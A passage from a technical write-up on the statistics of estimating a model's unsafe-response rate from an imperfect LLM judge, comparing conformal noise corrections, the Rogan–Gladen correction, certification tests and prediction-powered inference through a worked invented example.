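The multiplier falls from 1.08 to 0.5, and the estimated coverage at the threshold from the earlier example drops from 93% to about 68%. The formula is more cautious than necessary here because it uses the end of the interval nearest zero and then subtracts the interval's whole width. Subtracting the width protects against classifiers that rank the two groups in the wrong order.

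The margin also grows, because the multiplier |*v*| becomes 0.9 + 0.4 and the formula adds 2 × α_V × *v̄*, where *v̄* is an upper limit on |*v*| that the evaluator sets in advance. With α_V = 0.01, which Sesia and colleagues found to work well, and *v̄* = 1.5, the margin at 112 flagged responses is about 0.54. Reducing it to 0.10 takes roughly 9,000 flagged responses, about three times as many as when the error rates are known exactly.

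In simulations with two classes, this version was clearly better than no correction only when the data for fitting the noise model included many clean labels. Using a point estimate of the noise level worked about as well as using the true value. Sesia and colleagues call using a point estimate "partly heuristic", because Theorem 2 assumes a known matrix and Theorem 4 requires the full confidence region.

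Sesia and colleagues also propose an "optimistic" variant that uses either the corrected or the uncorrected threshold, whichever is lower. In the running example it would use the uncorrected threshold, and so include "unsafe" in the prediction sets of about four in five safe responses. They prove that the variant keeps its coverage if Δ(*t*) is at least δ − (1 − α)/*n* at every *t*. Taken literally, this condition fails for any realistic sample, because Δ is zero at a threshold high enough to include every label, while δ exceeds (1 − α)/*n* once there are more than a few flagged responses. The variant's good results in the simulations support it better than the theorem does.

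### Later methods

Several later methods need less data, mostly because they guarantee less or assume simpler noise. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, concentrate on uniform flips, writing β for the share of labels drawn at random from all *K* classes. They take the earlier identity between noisy coverage, true coverage and set size, and solve it for the true coverage:

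true coverage = [noisy coverage − β × (average set size ÷ *K*)] ÷ (1 − β).

They choose the threshold at which this estimate equals 1 − α, with no added margin, and find that the sets reach the target coverage in practice. Their guarantee also has a different form. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of *n* calibration cases, coverage is within

√(ln(4/η) / (2*n*)) × (1 + β)/(1 − β)

of the target. An evaluator who needs coverage of at least 1 − α can raise the target by this amount. The number of classes does not appear in the formula, which is the main advantage over Sesia and colleagues' margin in problems with a hundred classes.

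That advantage disappears with two. For a judge that gets 3% of labels wrong in each direction, 2,000 labels give a usable bound of 3.7 points at 95% confidence. But the bound is for marginal coverage, and it assumes uniform noise, which does not describe the invented judge because its two error rates differ.

The assumptions are fully met when someone adds the noise on purpose. In *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025), each user randomises a sensitive label before sending it to an untrusted party. With two labels and a privacy parameter of 1, a user sends the true label with probability 73% and the other one with probability 27%. The recipient knows these probabilities, and they depend only on the true label. An evaluator using an LLM judge has to estimate the judge's error probabilities and argue that they depend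 only on the true label.

*Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage* (Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with the shortage of rare labels by giving up the label-conditional guarantee. The method replaces M with a matrix T that gives the probability of each noisy label given each true label. For a judge, T contains only the sensitivity, the false-flag rate and their complements. Unlike M, T does not depend on the unsafe rate, so an evaluator can estimate it from pairs of human and judge labels, or reuse an estimate from another dataset if the judge errs in the same way there.

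The margin now shrinks as the whole calibration set grows, rather than as its rarest class grows. For two labels, the published formula reduces to *c*(*n*) whatever the error rates are. With 2,000 responses, this is 0.014, compared with 0.44 for the label-conditional method. The 0.014 margin is slightly too small because negative weights in the inverse of T offset positive ones in the formula, which understates the sampling error when labels are very noisy. Using the absolute values of the weights gives 0.018 for the invented judge, still far below 0.44.

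Bortolotti and colleagues argue for this trade using satellite images in six land-cover classes, the rarest of which makes up about 0.1% of the data. They call label-conditional coverage "completely impractical" for these data. With calibration sets of up to 19,500 images, the label-conditional prediction sets were much larger than the others. The marginal method achieved valid coverage with smaller sets than uncorrected calibration. On the CIFAR-10H images, where classes are equally common, they found label-conditional coverage more appealing once the calibration set reached about 10,000 images.

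For a safety evaluation, the trade loses the part of the guarantee that matters, because a method that always outputs {safe} would satisfy the remaining guarantee.

Feldman and colleagues instead assume that the person calibrating knows which labels are corrupted and has extra data, such as an annotator's level of expertise, that explains the corruption. One of their methods reweights the clean cases to make up for the missing ones. Another replaces each corrupted label with a prediction plus a randomly drawn error. They also take the union of the prediction sets from these methods and ordinary calibration, which is valid if the assumptions of at least one method hold.

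The evaluator does not know which of the judge's verdicts are wrong, so the closest match is to treat human-audited responses as clean and all others as missing a label. Reweighting is then attractive, because the evaluator chooses which responses to audit and so knows the weights exactly. If humans label every flagged response and one in twenty of the passed ones, each labelled pass counts twenty times as much as a labelled flag. The imputation method is less useful, since it adds numerical errors to numerical predictions and does not directly apply to yes-or-no labels. Unions are also less attractive with two labels, because two sets that disagree combine into {safe, unsafe}.

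### The correction already contains the unsafe rate

All the corrections that use M or T start from information that is enough to calculate the unsafe rate. For the invented judge, M says that 48.1% of flagged responses and 0.3% of passed ones are unsafe. Combining these with the flag rate gives

0.056 × 0.481 + 0.944 × 0.003 = 0.03,

which is the unsafe rate of 3%. T leads to the same number, because the evaluator can put the sensitivity and false-flag rate into the flag-rate equation and solve it. Anyone who can correct the conformal threshold in this way could therefore have estimated the rate first, without a classifier, scores or prediction sets.

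The corrected sets are still useful for decisions about individual responses, such as which ones to send to a human reviewer, although the theory for such decisions is incomplete. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work on label noise deals with predictions for a single new case, and that the effect of noisy labels on conformal selection, which picks a subset of cases from a batch, remains largely unexplored. For reporting a rate, the uncertainty that matters is in the judge's error rates, and the conformal step is unnecessary.

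## Correcting the rate and giving an ordinary confidence interval

An evaluator who only needs to report a rate can treat it as a fixed unknown number and correct the flag rate directly, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such tests in 1978, and Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published a better confidence interval for it in 2014. Lee and colleagues apply both to LLM judges.

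### Solving for the unsafe rate

The flag-rate equation can be rearranged as

flag rate = false-flag rate + (sensitivity − false-flag rate) × unsafe rate,

so

unsafe rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate).

Subtracting the false-flag rate removes the flags that a perfectly safe model would get. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. Each extra percentage point of unsafe responses adds J points to the flag rate, and dividing by J corrects for this.

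The Rogan–Gladen estimator replaces each unknown in this formula with an estimate, using the evaluation for the flag rate and an audit for the two error rates. Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers, for which the estimate and both ends of its interval are one minus those given here.

Suppose that the audit in the running example contains 100 unsafe responses, of which the judge flagged 90, and 300 safe ones, of which it flagged 9. The estimate is

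(0.056 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.030,

or 3.0%, close to the truth. The audit happens to match the judge's true error rates exactly, which a real audit rarely would.

### Three sources of error

The estimate depends on three measured proportions, and each has sampling error. The delta method approximates the combined effect by asking how far the estimate moves when each input moves a little. Write *u* for the unsafe rate, *r* for the flag rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false-flag rate. The slopes are

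- 1/J for the flag rate,
- −(1 − *u*)/J for the false-flag rate,
- −*u*/J for the sensitivity.

If the audit and the evaluation are independent, the variance is the sum of each input's variance times its squared slope:

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *u*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *u*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ J²,

where *n* is the number of responses the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the audit. As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) note in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the 1978 paper already contained this formula.

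| Source of error | Data | Standard error from this source alone | Share of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | 112 of 2,000 | 0.59 points | 22% |
| False-flag rate | 9 of 300 | 1.10 points | 77% |
| Sensitivity | 90 of 100 | 0.10 points | 1% |
| Total | | 1.25 points | 100% |

The 95% interval is 3.0% ± 2.5 points, or 0.5% to 5.4%. It is about two and a half times as wide as the uncorrected interval of 4.6% to 6.6%, but it contains the true rate.

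The estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate because nearly all responses are safe. A one-point error in that rate moves the estimate by 1.1 points, while a one-point error in the sensitivity moves it by only 0.03 points. If the judge had flagged 12 of the 300 safe responses instead of 9, the estimate would have been 1.9%.

Having the judge grade more responses hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of graded responses, the same audit would only shrink the margin from 2.5 points to 2.2. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about calibration with human labels in general. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that the false-positive term dominates for rare violations, so it bases its validation budgets on the number of negatives. An evaluator could likewise use most of the audit's labels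 on safe responses.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with nearly the same numbers. Among 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%. But the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive, so the standard error is 3.7 percentage points. A 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%.

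### A better interval for small counts

The delta interval relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when an audit contains only a few errors. If the audit contains no false flags, the formula treats the false-flag rate as known to be zero.

Lang and Reiczigel's interval, which Lee and colleagues adopt, is calculated after adding one imaginary flagged response and one imaginary passed response to each audit group, and about two of each to the evaluation. In the running example, the false-flag rate becomes 10/302, the sensitivity becomes 91/102, and the flag rate rises slightly to 5.7%. A further shift, here −0.06 points, accounts for the curvature of the formula. The adjusted interval is 0.1% to 5.3%.

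That is close to the delta interval, and with nine false flags the choice between them matters little. By direct calculation, the delta interval would cover the true rate in about 94% of repetitions of the running example. When it missed, it would usually lie entirely above the true rate, because an audit that happens to find few false flags makes the estimate too high and the margin too narrow.

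The problem is worse when the validation sample contains fewer errors. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) studied an early Covid-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,300 people tested positive. The test's makers and users had found 2 false positives in 401 samples from before the pandemic. In simulations based on these numbers, the nominal 95% delta interval covered the true rate about 90% of the time, and two bootstrap intervals (which resample the data) did no better. About 13% of such validation samples would contain no false positives, and the delta interval then usually misses the true rate.

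*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) compares intervals on a million simulated data sets, covering 1,000 combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes. The Lang–Reiczigel interval contained the true prevalence about 95% of the time or slightly more. A Bayesian interval did equally well and was a little shorter. The original Rogan–Gladen interval contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time, and it was much shorter than the Lang–Reiczigel interval. In the running example the two have nearly the same length, so the version in the simulation may have left out the audit's uncertainty. If so, its poor coverage is a reason to include that uncertainty, not a reason to reject the full formula.

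Evaluators who want a guarantee at any sample size can use a more conservative method. The simplest is projection, which puts an exact interval around each of the three proportions and takes the lowest and highest unsafe rates that these intervals allow. To get 95% confidence overall, each interval needs a confidence level of about 98.3%. DiCiccio and colleagues found that projection intervals were about 45% longer than delta intervals on the antibody data and almost always contained the true value. For the running example, projection gives roughly 0% to 7%. DiCiccio and colleagues also construct less conservative intervals by testing each possible unsafe rate and keeping those that the test does not reject. One version has guaranteed coverage. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai and colleagues, 2020) provides another interval that is valid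 at any sample size, at least for unweighted data.

The adjusted interval is a reasonable default when the audit contains about ten or more false flags. If it contains only one or two, the evaluator should use an exact method.

### Simulations and the Chatbot Arena test

Lee and colleagues tested their interval on simulated evaluations of 1,000 responses, with an audit of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The judge accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies from 0 to 1. The adjusted interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at all 21 values. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except near the accuracy at which the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

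Other simulations used different error rates and a larger audit, with similar results. But the judge's error rate for each class was always 10% or 30%, so an audit of 100 per class would contain about ten or more errors. These simulations therefore provide little evidence about the case that caused problems in the antibody survey, where the test rarely gave a false positive.

The test on real data used Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Lee and colleagues estimated win rates for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the users' votes as the truth. They randomly assigned 10% of the comparisons to the audit and the rest to the evaluation, and repeated this 100 times. The 95% intervals covered the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, depending on the model. This probably slightly overstates the coverage, because each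 evaluation set contained 90% of the votes and so could not differ much from the full set.

The intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, or a margin of about 9 to 13 percentage points. That may be precise enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it would be useless for measuring an unsafe rate of 3%.

The added variance can also make the ranking of models less accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a small audit, the raw scores put all six models in the right order in 86% of splits, while the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With 40% of the comparisons in the audit, the correction raised the share from 61% to 75%. For two weaker judges, it helped even with the small audit.

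Comparing two models is easier if the judge has the same error rates on both. The difference in unsafe rates is then the difference in flag rates divided by J, because the false-flag rate cancels. Suppose a second model has an unsafe rate of 1% and a flag rate of 3.9%, also from 2,000 responses. With one shared audit, the estimated difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 points. With a separate audit of the same size for each model, the margin grows to 3.4 points and the interval includes zero.

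The shared audit can get the sign of a difference wrong, though. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where it estimated a negative difference between two models with high confidence, although the true difference was positive, because the judge's error rates differed between the models. Separate corrections avoid this problem but may leave the direction of the difference unclear. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately and got an interval for their difference from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which the paper says cannot support a headline claim.

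### Certifying that a model is below a limit

Sometimes the evaluator has to decide whether the unsafe rate is below a limit such as 5%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the unsafe rate is at or above the limit, and the evaluator certifies the model only if the test rejects it. The test is designed to keep the probability of certifying a model that is over the limit at or below a chosen level, usually 5%.

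The test translates the limit into a flag rate. If *L* is the limit, a model exactly at the limit has a flag rate of

translated limit = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *L*.

For the running example this is 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.05, or 7.35%. The observed flag rate of 5.6% is lower, but both the flag rate and the translated limit contain sampling error, so the evaluator needs a stricter cut-off:

cut-off = translated limit − 1.645 × √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n* + *L*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *L*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀),

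where *t* is the translated limit and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error level. The three terms are the same sources of error as before, but now at an unsafe rate of *L*. The cut-off is 5.52%. The judge flagged 5.6%, so the model narrowly fails. It would have passed with 110 flags instead of 112.

If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, only the first term would remain, the cut-off would be 6.39%, and the model would pass comfortably. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap" and prove that it persists however many responses the judge grades. In the running example, a model with a true unsafe rate of 3% has a 47% chance of certification by the normal approximation. That chance rises to 58% with unlimited judge labels and the same audit, and to 94% with known error rates and the original 2,000 responses.

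Feng and colleagues ran the test on three datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. SafeRLHF contains responses from the model Alpaca-7B that humans have labelled safe or unsafe, and Llama and other models served as judges. On the other two, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, which contain online comments, the test was used to certify the error rate of a small toxicity classifier, with a larger model judging whether each classification was right. The test kept false certifications at the intended 5% on all three datasets. With good judges, it certified acceptable models much more often than a test on the human labels alone, but with poor judges it could do worse. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge only to make the human estimate more precise, usually did better still, though no practical method matched the version of the test with known error rates.

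Restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range can narrow the gap. Feng and colleagues found that this makes the test more powerful, especially with small audits, but they warn that it can certify too many unsafe models if the range is wrong. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) take the range from the audit itself. They fit the unsafe rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood, while keeping each error rate within a 75% credible interval. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. However, a 75% interval will often exclude the true error rate, which can bias the estimate. The lower mean squared error is useful for a point estimate but does not make a certification valid.

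### Whether the certification guarantee holds

Feng and colleagues say that their test "theoretically guarantees finite-sample Type-I error control", where a type-I error is certifying a model that is over the limit. Their Theorem 5.1 proves less than this. It bounds the probability of such an error by the chosen level plus a term of order

1/√*n* + 1/√*m*₁ + 1/√*m*₀.

This guarantee is asymptotic. The extra term vanishes as the samples grow, but the theorem gives no constant for it and so sets no definite limit for any particular audit.

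In the running example, the approximation is conservative. By direct calculation, a model with an unsafe rate of exactly 5% would be certified about 3% of the time. An audit that overestimates the false-flag rate makes the model look safer than it is, but it also increases the estimated variance, which lowers the cut-off.

An audit that overestimates sensitivity also makes the model look safer, but it reduces the estimated variance. For example, suppose a judge never flags a safe response and catches 90% of unsafe ones, and the model's true unsafe rate is exactly at the 5% limit. An audit of 200 random responses would contain about ten unsafe ones. The judge catches all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the formula then treats the sensitivity as exactly 1. If the judge grades 10,000 responses, the cut-off for certification is then a flag rate of 4.64%, but the expected flag rate is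 only 4.5%. Overall, the model is certified about 26% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Grading 100,000 responses raises this to about 35%.

So the finite-sample claim is false as stated. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the normal approximation may lose precision with rare failures or extremely small audits (fewer than five cases, for example), and they suggest exact bounds as a remedy. But an audit of 200 could realistically contain only ten unsafe responses, which is already too few for this judge. The adjusted interval would usually prevent this error, because it counts ten unsafe responses caught out of ten as eleven out of twelve.

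The theorem's guarantee can hold only on average over the audit's errors, which is how the proof treats it, but the wording also suggests that it holds for the evaluator's particular audit. If that audit overestimates the judge's sensitivity, the error can't be corrected from the judge's labels. Feng and colleagues give a real example from the hate-speech data, where an audit of 25 answers led their test to certify a classifier with an error rate of 41%, although the limit was 30%. In that audit, the judge had caught all eight of the classifier's errors and wrongly objected to nine of its 17 correct answers.

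### Impossible estimates

The corrected estimate is negative when the flag rate in the evaluation is lower than the false-flag rate in the audit, and it exceeds 100% when the flag rate is higher than the sensitivity. Chance alone can cause either result. The probability of a negative estimate is about 1% in the running example and about one third for a model with an unsafe rate of 0.5%.

Evaluators usually report a negative estimate as 0%. This is harmless if they also report the upper end of the interval, which would typically be near 3% for that model. But an evaluator who does this in many policy areas and then averages the results will overstate the overall rate.

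An impossible estimate can also mean that the audit does not match the evaluation. In that case, Flor and colleagues advise against correcting the rate until the evaluator has clarified whether the error rates apply. One of their examples is a published survey of *Helicobacter pylori* infection in Australia, where correcting for the test's errors would have produced negative prevalences in two age groups.

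*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied Lee and colleagues' formula to accuracy scores for several LLM judges, and 30 of 35 corrected scores came out above 100%. For 28 of them, the entire confidence interval was above 100%, so sampling error was not the cause. The judges' error rates came from a full test set that was harder than the subsets the paper applied them to.

In safety work, this could happen if the audit concentrated on borderline safe responses. If the judge flagged 24 of 300 such responses (8%), the estimate for the running example would be −2.9%, and the delta interval, truncated at zero, would be 0% to 1.1%. A reader who saw only that interval would think the model very safe, although the true rate is 3%. Evaluators should publish the untruncated estimate along with the interval.

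### Judges close to chance

The correction also fails when J is small. The formula divides by J, so the standard error grows as 1/J, and at J = 0 the flag rate contains no information about the unsafe rate. If a judge flags 60% of unsafe responses and 50% of safe ones, the margin with the running example's sample sizes is about 59 percentage points in each direction. Even that margin is unreliable if the audit data are consistent with J = 0, because the data are then compatible with any unsafe rate.

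*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that high accuracy does not prevent this. In the running example, a judge that passes every response agrees with the reference labels on 97% of them, but its J is 0.

Low values of J occur in practice. Fiedler measured J for judges grading answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For Mistral Large grading the answers of Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. For the same judge grading the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, J was 0.38. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its interval before trusting any corrected score, and adding this to a system card would take little extra effort.

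Even with a good judge, a small audit can make the corrected estimate worse than the raw flag rate. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction reduces bias once the audit is large enough, which takes only about 30 labels for a judge that is right 60% of the time in each class. But total error also includes variance. In the running example, the root-mean-square error is about 2.7 points for the flag rate and 1.25 points for the corrected estimate. With fewer than about 54 safe responses in the audit, the corrected estimate would have the larger error.

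Even then, the evaluator should not report the flag rate with its narrow interval, which is almost certain to miss the true rate. The corrected interval would be wide but would reflect how little the evaluator had learned from the audit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that estimators that start from the human labels give shorter intervals than this correction, and that the difference is largest when the judge is close to guessing.

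## Using the judge only to sharpen a human audit

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the evaluator has humans label a random sample of responses and estimates the unsafe rate from those labels. The evaluator uses the judge's verdicts on other responses only to reduce the sampling error, and so doesn't need to model the judge's mistakes.

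### The difference estimator

Count a label as 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. For any judge, good or bad,

unsafe rate = flag rate − average of (judge's label − human label).

The last term is the judge's average error. PPI estimates the flag rate from the responses that only the judge has labelled, and the average error from the audit.

Suppose the evaluator draws 400 more responses at random from the same source as the 2,000 in the running example, and both humans and the judge label them.

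| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe by the reference labelling | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Safe by the reference labelling | 12 | 376 | 388 |
| Total | 23 | 377 | 400 |

In the audit of 400 responses, the judge flagged 23 and the humans called 12 unsafe, so the judge's flag rate was 2.75 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the 5.6% flag rate in the evaluation gives an unsafe rate of 2.85%.

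The subtraction works because the audited responses are drawn at random from the evaluation. The judge might flag every answer that names a drug, or miss every unsafe answer in one language. On average, a random audit contains such cases in the same proportion as the evaluation, so the judge's expected average error is the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen correction is also protected when the audit is random, but it needs assumptions about the noise when the audited responses come from somewhere else.

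The evaluator controls random selection but can easily spoil it. Two of the conditions listed in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) matter most here. The labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population, and nobody may have used the labelled cases to build the predictor. An evaluator who rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the audit breaks the second condition, because the judge will then make fewer errors on the audited cases than on the rest. In a test with satellite predictions of house prices, Song and colleagues found that this kind of reuse made the intervals too narrow. They also found that when the chance of having a label depended on the outcome, every method was biased, including the one that used only the labelled cases. This could happen in a safety audit if annotators skipped the most disturbing responses.

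### When the judge makes the estimate worse

The PPI estimate has two independent sources of sampling error. Its variance is

*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (*d* − *b*²)/*m*,

where *r* is the flag rate among the *n* judged responses, *d* is the share of the *m* audited responses on which the judge and the humans disagree, and *b* is the judge's average error. They disagree on 13 of 400 responses, so this is

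0.056 × 0.944/2,000 + (0.0325 − 0.0275²)/400,

which gives a 95% margin of 2.0 points. The 12 unsafe responses in 400 give 3.0% ± 1.7 points without any help from the judge. Adding 2,000 verdicts has made the estimate less precise.

This is because PPI replaces counting unsafe responses with counting the judge's errors, which helps only if errors are, roughly speaking, rarer than unsafe responses. Here the judge is right 97% of the time, but the model is also safe 97% of the time, so there are about as many errors (13) as unsafe responses (12).

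Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = unsafe share in the audit + λ × (flag rate in the evaluation − flag rate in the audit).

With λ = 0 this is the human estimate, and with λ = 1 it is the PPI estimate above. Values in between make a small correction for luck in which responses were audited. The judge flagged 5.75% of the audit but only 5.6% of the evaluation, so the audit probably has a slightly higher share of unsafe responses than the evaluation does, and λ determines how far to lower the estimate to account for this.

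The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × [share of flagged responses that are unsafe − share of passed responses that are unsafe].

From the audit, this is 0.83 × (11/23 − 1/377), or about 0.40. The estimate is then 3.00 − 0.40 × 0.15, or 2.94%. Its variance is

(variance of the human estimate) × [1 − ρ² × *n*/(*n* + *m*)],

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. In the audit ρ is 0.65 and its square is 0.42, so the judge removes 35% of the variance.

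| Method, all using the same 400 + 2,000 responses | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 3.00% | ±1.67 |
| PPI, untuned | 2.85% | ±2.02 |
| PPI, tuned | 2.94% | ±1.35 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.83% | ±2.26 |

The margin in the last row differs from the 2.5 points that the same correction gave earlier because the earlier audit had a different design, with 100 unsafe and 300 safe responses. We can't rank the methods by comparing widths from the two audits, which also need different amounts of labelling. Finding 100 unsafe responses by random labelling would take about 3,300 labels at an unsafe rate of 3%, and those labels alone would give a margin of about 0.6 points. An evaluator with a small budget would have to take the unsafe responses from another dataset and assume that the judge makes errors on them at the same rate.

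When the methods share one random audit, the comparison is fair, and the Rogan–Gladen correction ranks last. It uses the audit only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that 12 of the 400 responses were unsafe. Ignoring this count is sensible if the audit's unsafe rate differs from the evaluation's, in which case Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased. With a random audit, however, it discards the most direct evidence of the unsafe rate.

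### The efficient estimator

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* asks how small the variance can get with a random audit and no further assumptions. The best estimator translates each verdict into a probability. In the audit, 11 of 23 flagged responses were unsafe (47.8%), as was 1 of 377 passed ones (0.3%). The evaluator gives every flagged response the value 0.478 and every passed response the value 0.003, and averages over all 2,400. There are 135 flags in total, so the result is

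(135 × 0.478 + 2,265 × 0.00265)/2,400 = 2.94%.

The general formula then adds the average difference between the audit's human labels and these values, which is zero here by construction. Survey statisticians call this method post-stratification.

The answer is the same as for tuned PPI because, as the paper proves, tuned PPI and the efficient estimator have the same variance in large samples when labels are yes-or-no. A maximum-likelihood fit of the unsafe rate, the sensitivity and the false-flag rate to all the data at once also has this variance. That fit models the judge's errors, so modelling them does not in itself increase the variance, as long as the fit also uses the audit's own unsafe rate.

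The efficient estimator has an advantage over tuned PPI when the judge gives scores. If a judge rates harm from 1 to 5, tuned PPI's single weight λ treats each step up the scale as adding the same probability of being unsafe. The efficient estimator can instead use the observed unsafe share at each score. In the paper's simulations with three scores and a numerical outcome, both methods maintained their coverage, but the efficient estimator gave shorter intervals when the steps were unequal.

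The paper also compares the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B), with 414 to 494 votes per pair. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. In each of 1,000 random splits, 10% of the votes served as the audit and the judge's verdicts replaced the rest. The target was 90% coverage.

| Method | Mean interval width | Coverage |
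| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
| PPI, untuned | 0.35–0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| Tuned PPI, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | Close to 90% |

An interval 0.96 wide for a win rate excludes almost nothing. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, so a small J widens the interval.

The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone, which would have been hard to beat. With 41 to 49 votes per audit and win rates near one half, the standard formula gives 90% intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, and the best methods in the table don't seem to have produced narrower ones. For judges this weak, the variance formula predicts intervals at most about 10% shorter than those from the audit alone. So the experiment is good evidence against using the Rogan–Gladen correction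 with a small random audit and a poor judge, but it gives no reason to think these judges were worth using.

The paper's simulations don't resolve the question for safety evaluations either. They cover true rates from 10% to 90% and judges that are right 60% to 80% of the time, while safety evaluations typically have much lower rates and better judges.

### Leaving the judge out

An evaluator who can get human labels for 400 randomly chosen responses could estimate the unsafe rate from those labels alone. If 12 are unsafe, the exact 95% binomial interval is about 1.6% to 5.2%, and its guarantee holds at any sample size. If none are unsafe, the 95% upper bound is about 0.75%. PPI intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is less reliable when the audit has only a dozen unsafe responses.

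The tuned intervals are guaranteed to be better only in large samples, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the audit and that estimate adds error, although Angelopoulos and colleagues write that they "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact variance for small samples when λ and the final estimate are computed from separate parts of the data. It finds that tuned PPI beats using the human labels alone only if the correlation between the human and judge labels is high enough. For Gaussian data it must be at least 1/√(*m* − 2), which is 0.05 for 400 labels and 0.24 for 20. The running example's correlation of 0.65 is probably more than high enough, although its labels are 97% zeros, which is far from Gaussian.

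The bar is much higher for the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues compare it with spending the same number of human labels on a direct estimate, assuming unlimited judge labels. For a large random audit, the correction has the lower variance only if

J² × *u*(1 − *u*) ≥ (1 − *u*) × *f*(1 − *f*) + *u* × *s*(1 − *s*),

where *u* is the unsafe rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-flag rate. The left side is the variance in the judge's verdicts that comes from real differences between safe and unsafe responses. The right side is the variance that comes from the judge's inconsistency within each class. The condition therefore says that at least half the variance in the verdicts reflects the truth, which is the same as ρ² ≥ 0.5.

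For the running example the left side is 0.022 and the right side is 0.031, so this fairly good judge fails the condition. It would pass with a false-flag rate below about 2%. A judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be right at least 85% of the time when half the responses are unsafe, which is the most favourable case, and at least 97.3% of the time when 3% are unsafe. Feng and colleagues derive a similar condition for their certification test, which the running example also fails.

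Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, and none met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions. These results are sometimes discouraging for the correction, but a judge that fails the condition can still improve a tuned estimate, as the running example shows.

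### How many human labels a judge can save

In the running example, tuned PPI with 400 labels is as precise as about 616 human labels alone. Having the judge grade more responses would help a little, but even unlimited verdicts would raise that figure only to about 690.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this ceiling applies to every unbiased method that combines a random audit with yes-or-no verdicts. No such method can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than

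1/(1 − ρ²).

They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model passes. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels. In a safety evaluation, this condition means that the judge makes at least as many errors as the model gives unsafe responses. In the invented example, the judge makes 64 errors on 2,000 responses, 60 of which are unsafe, so the limit narrowly applies.

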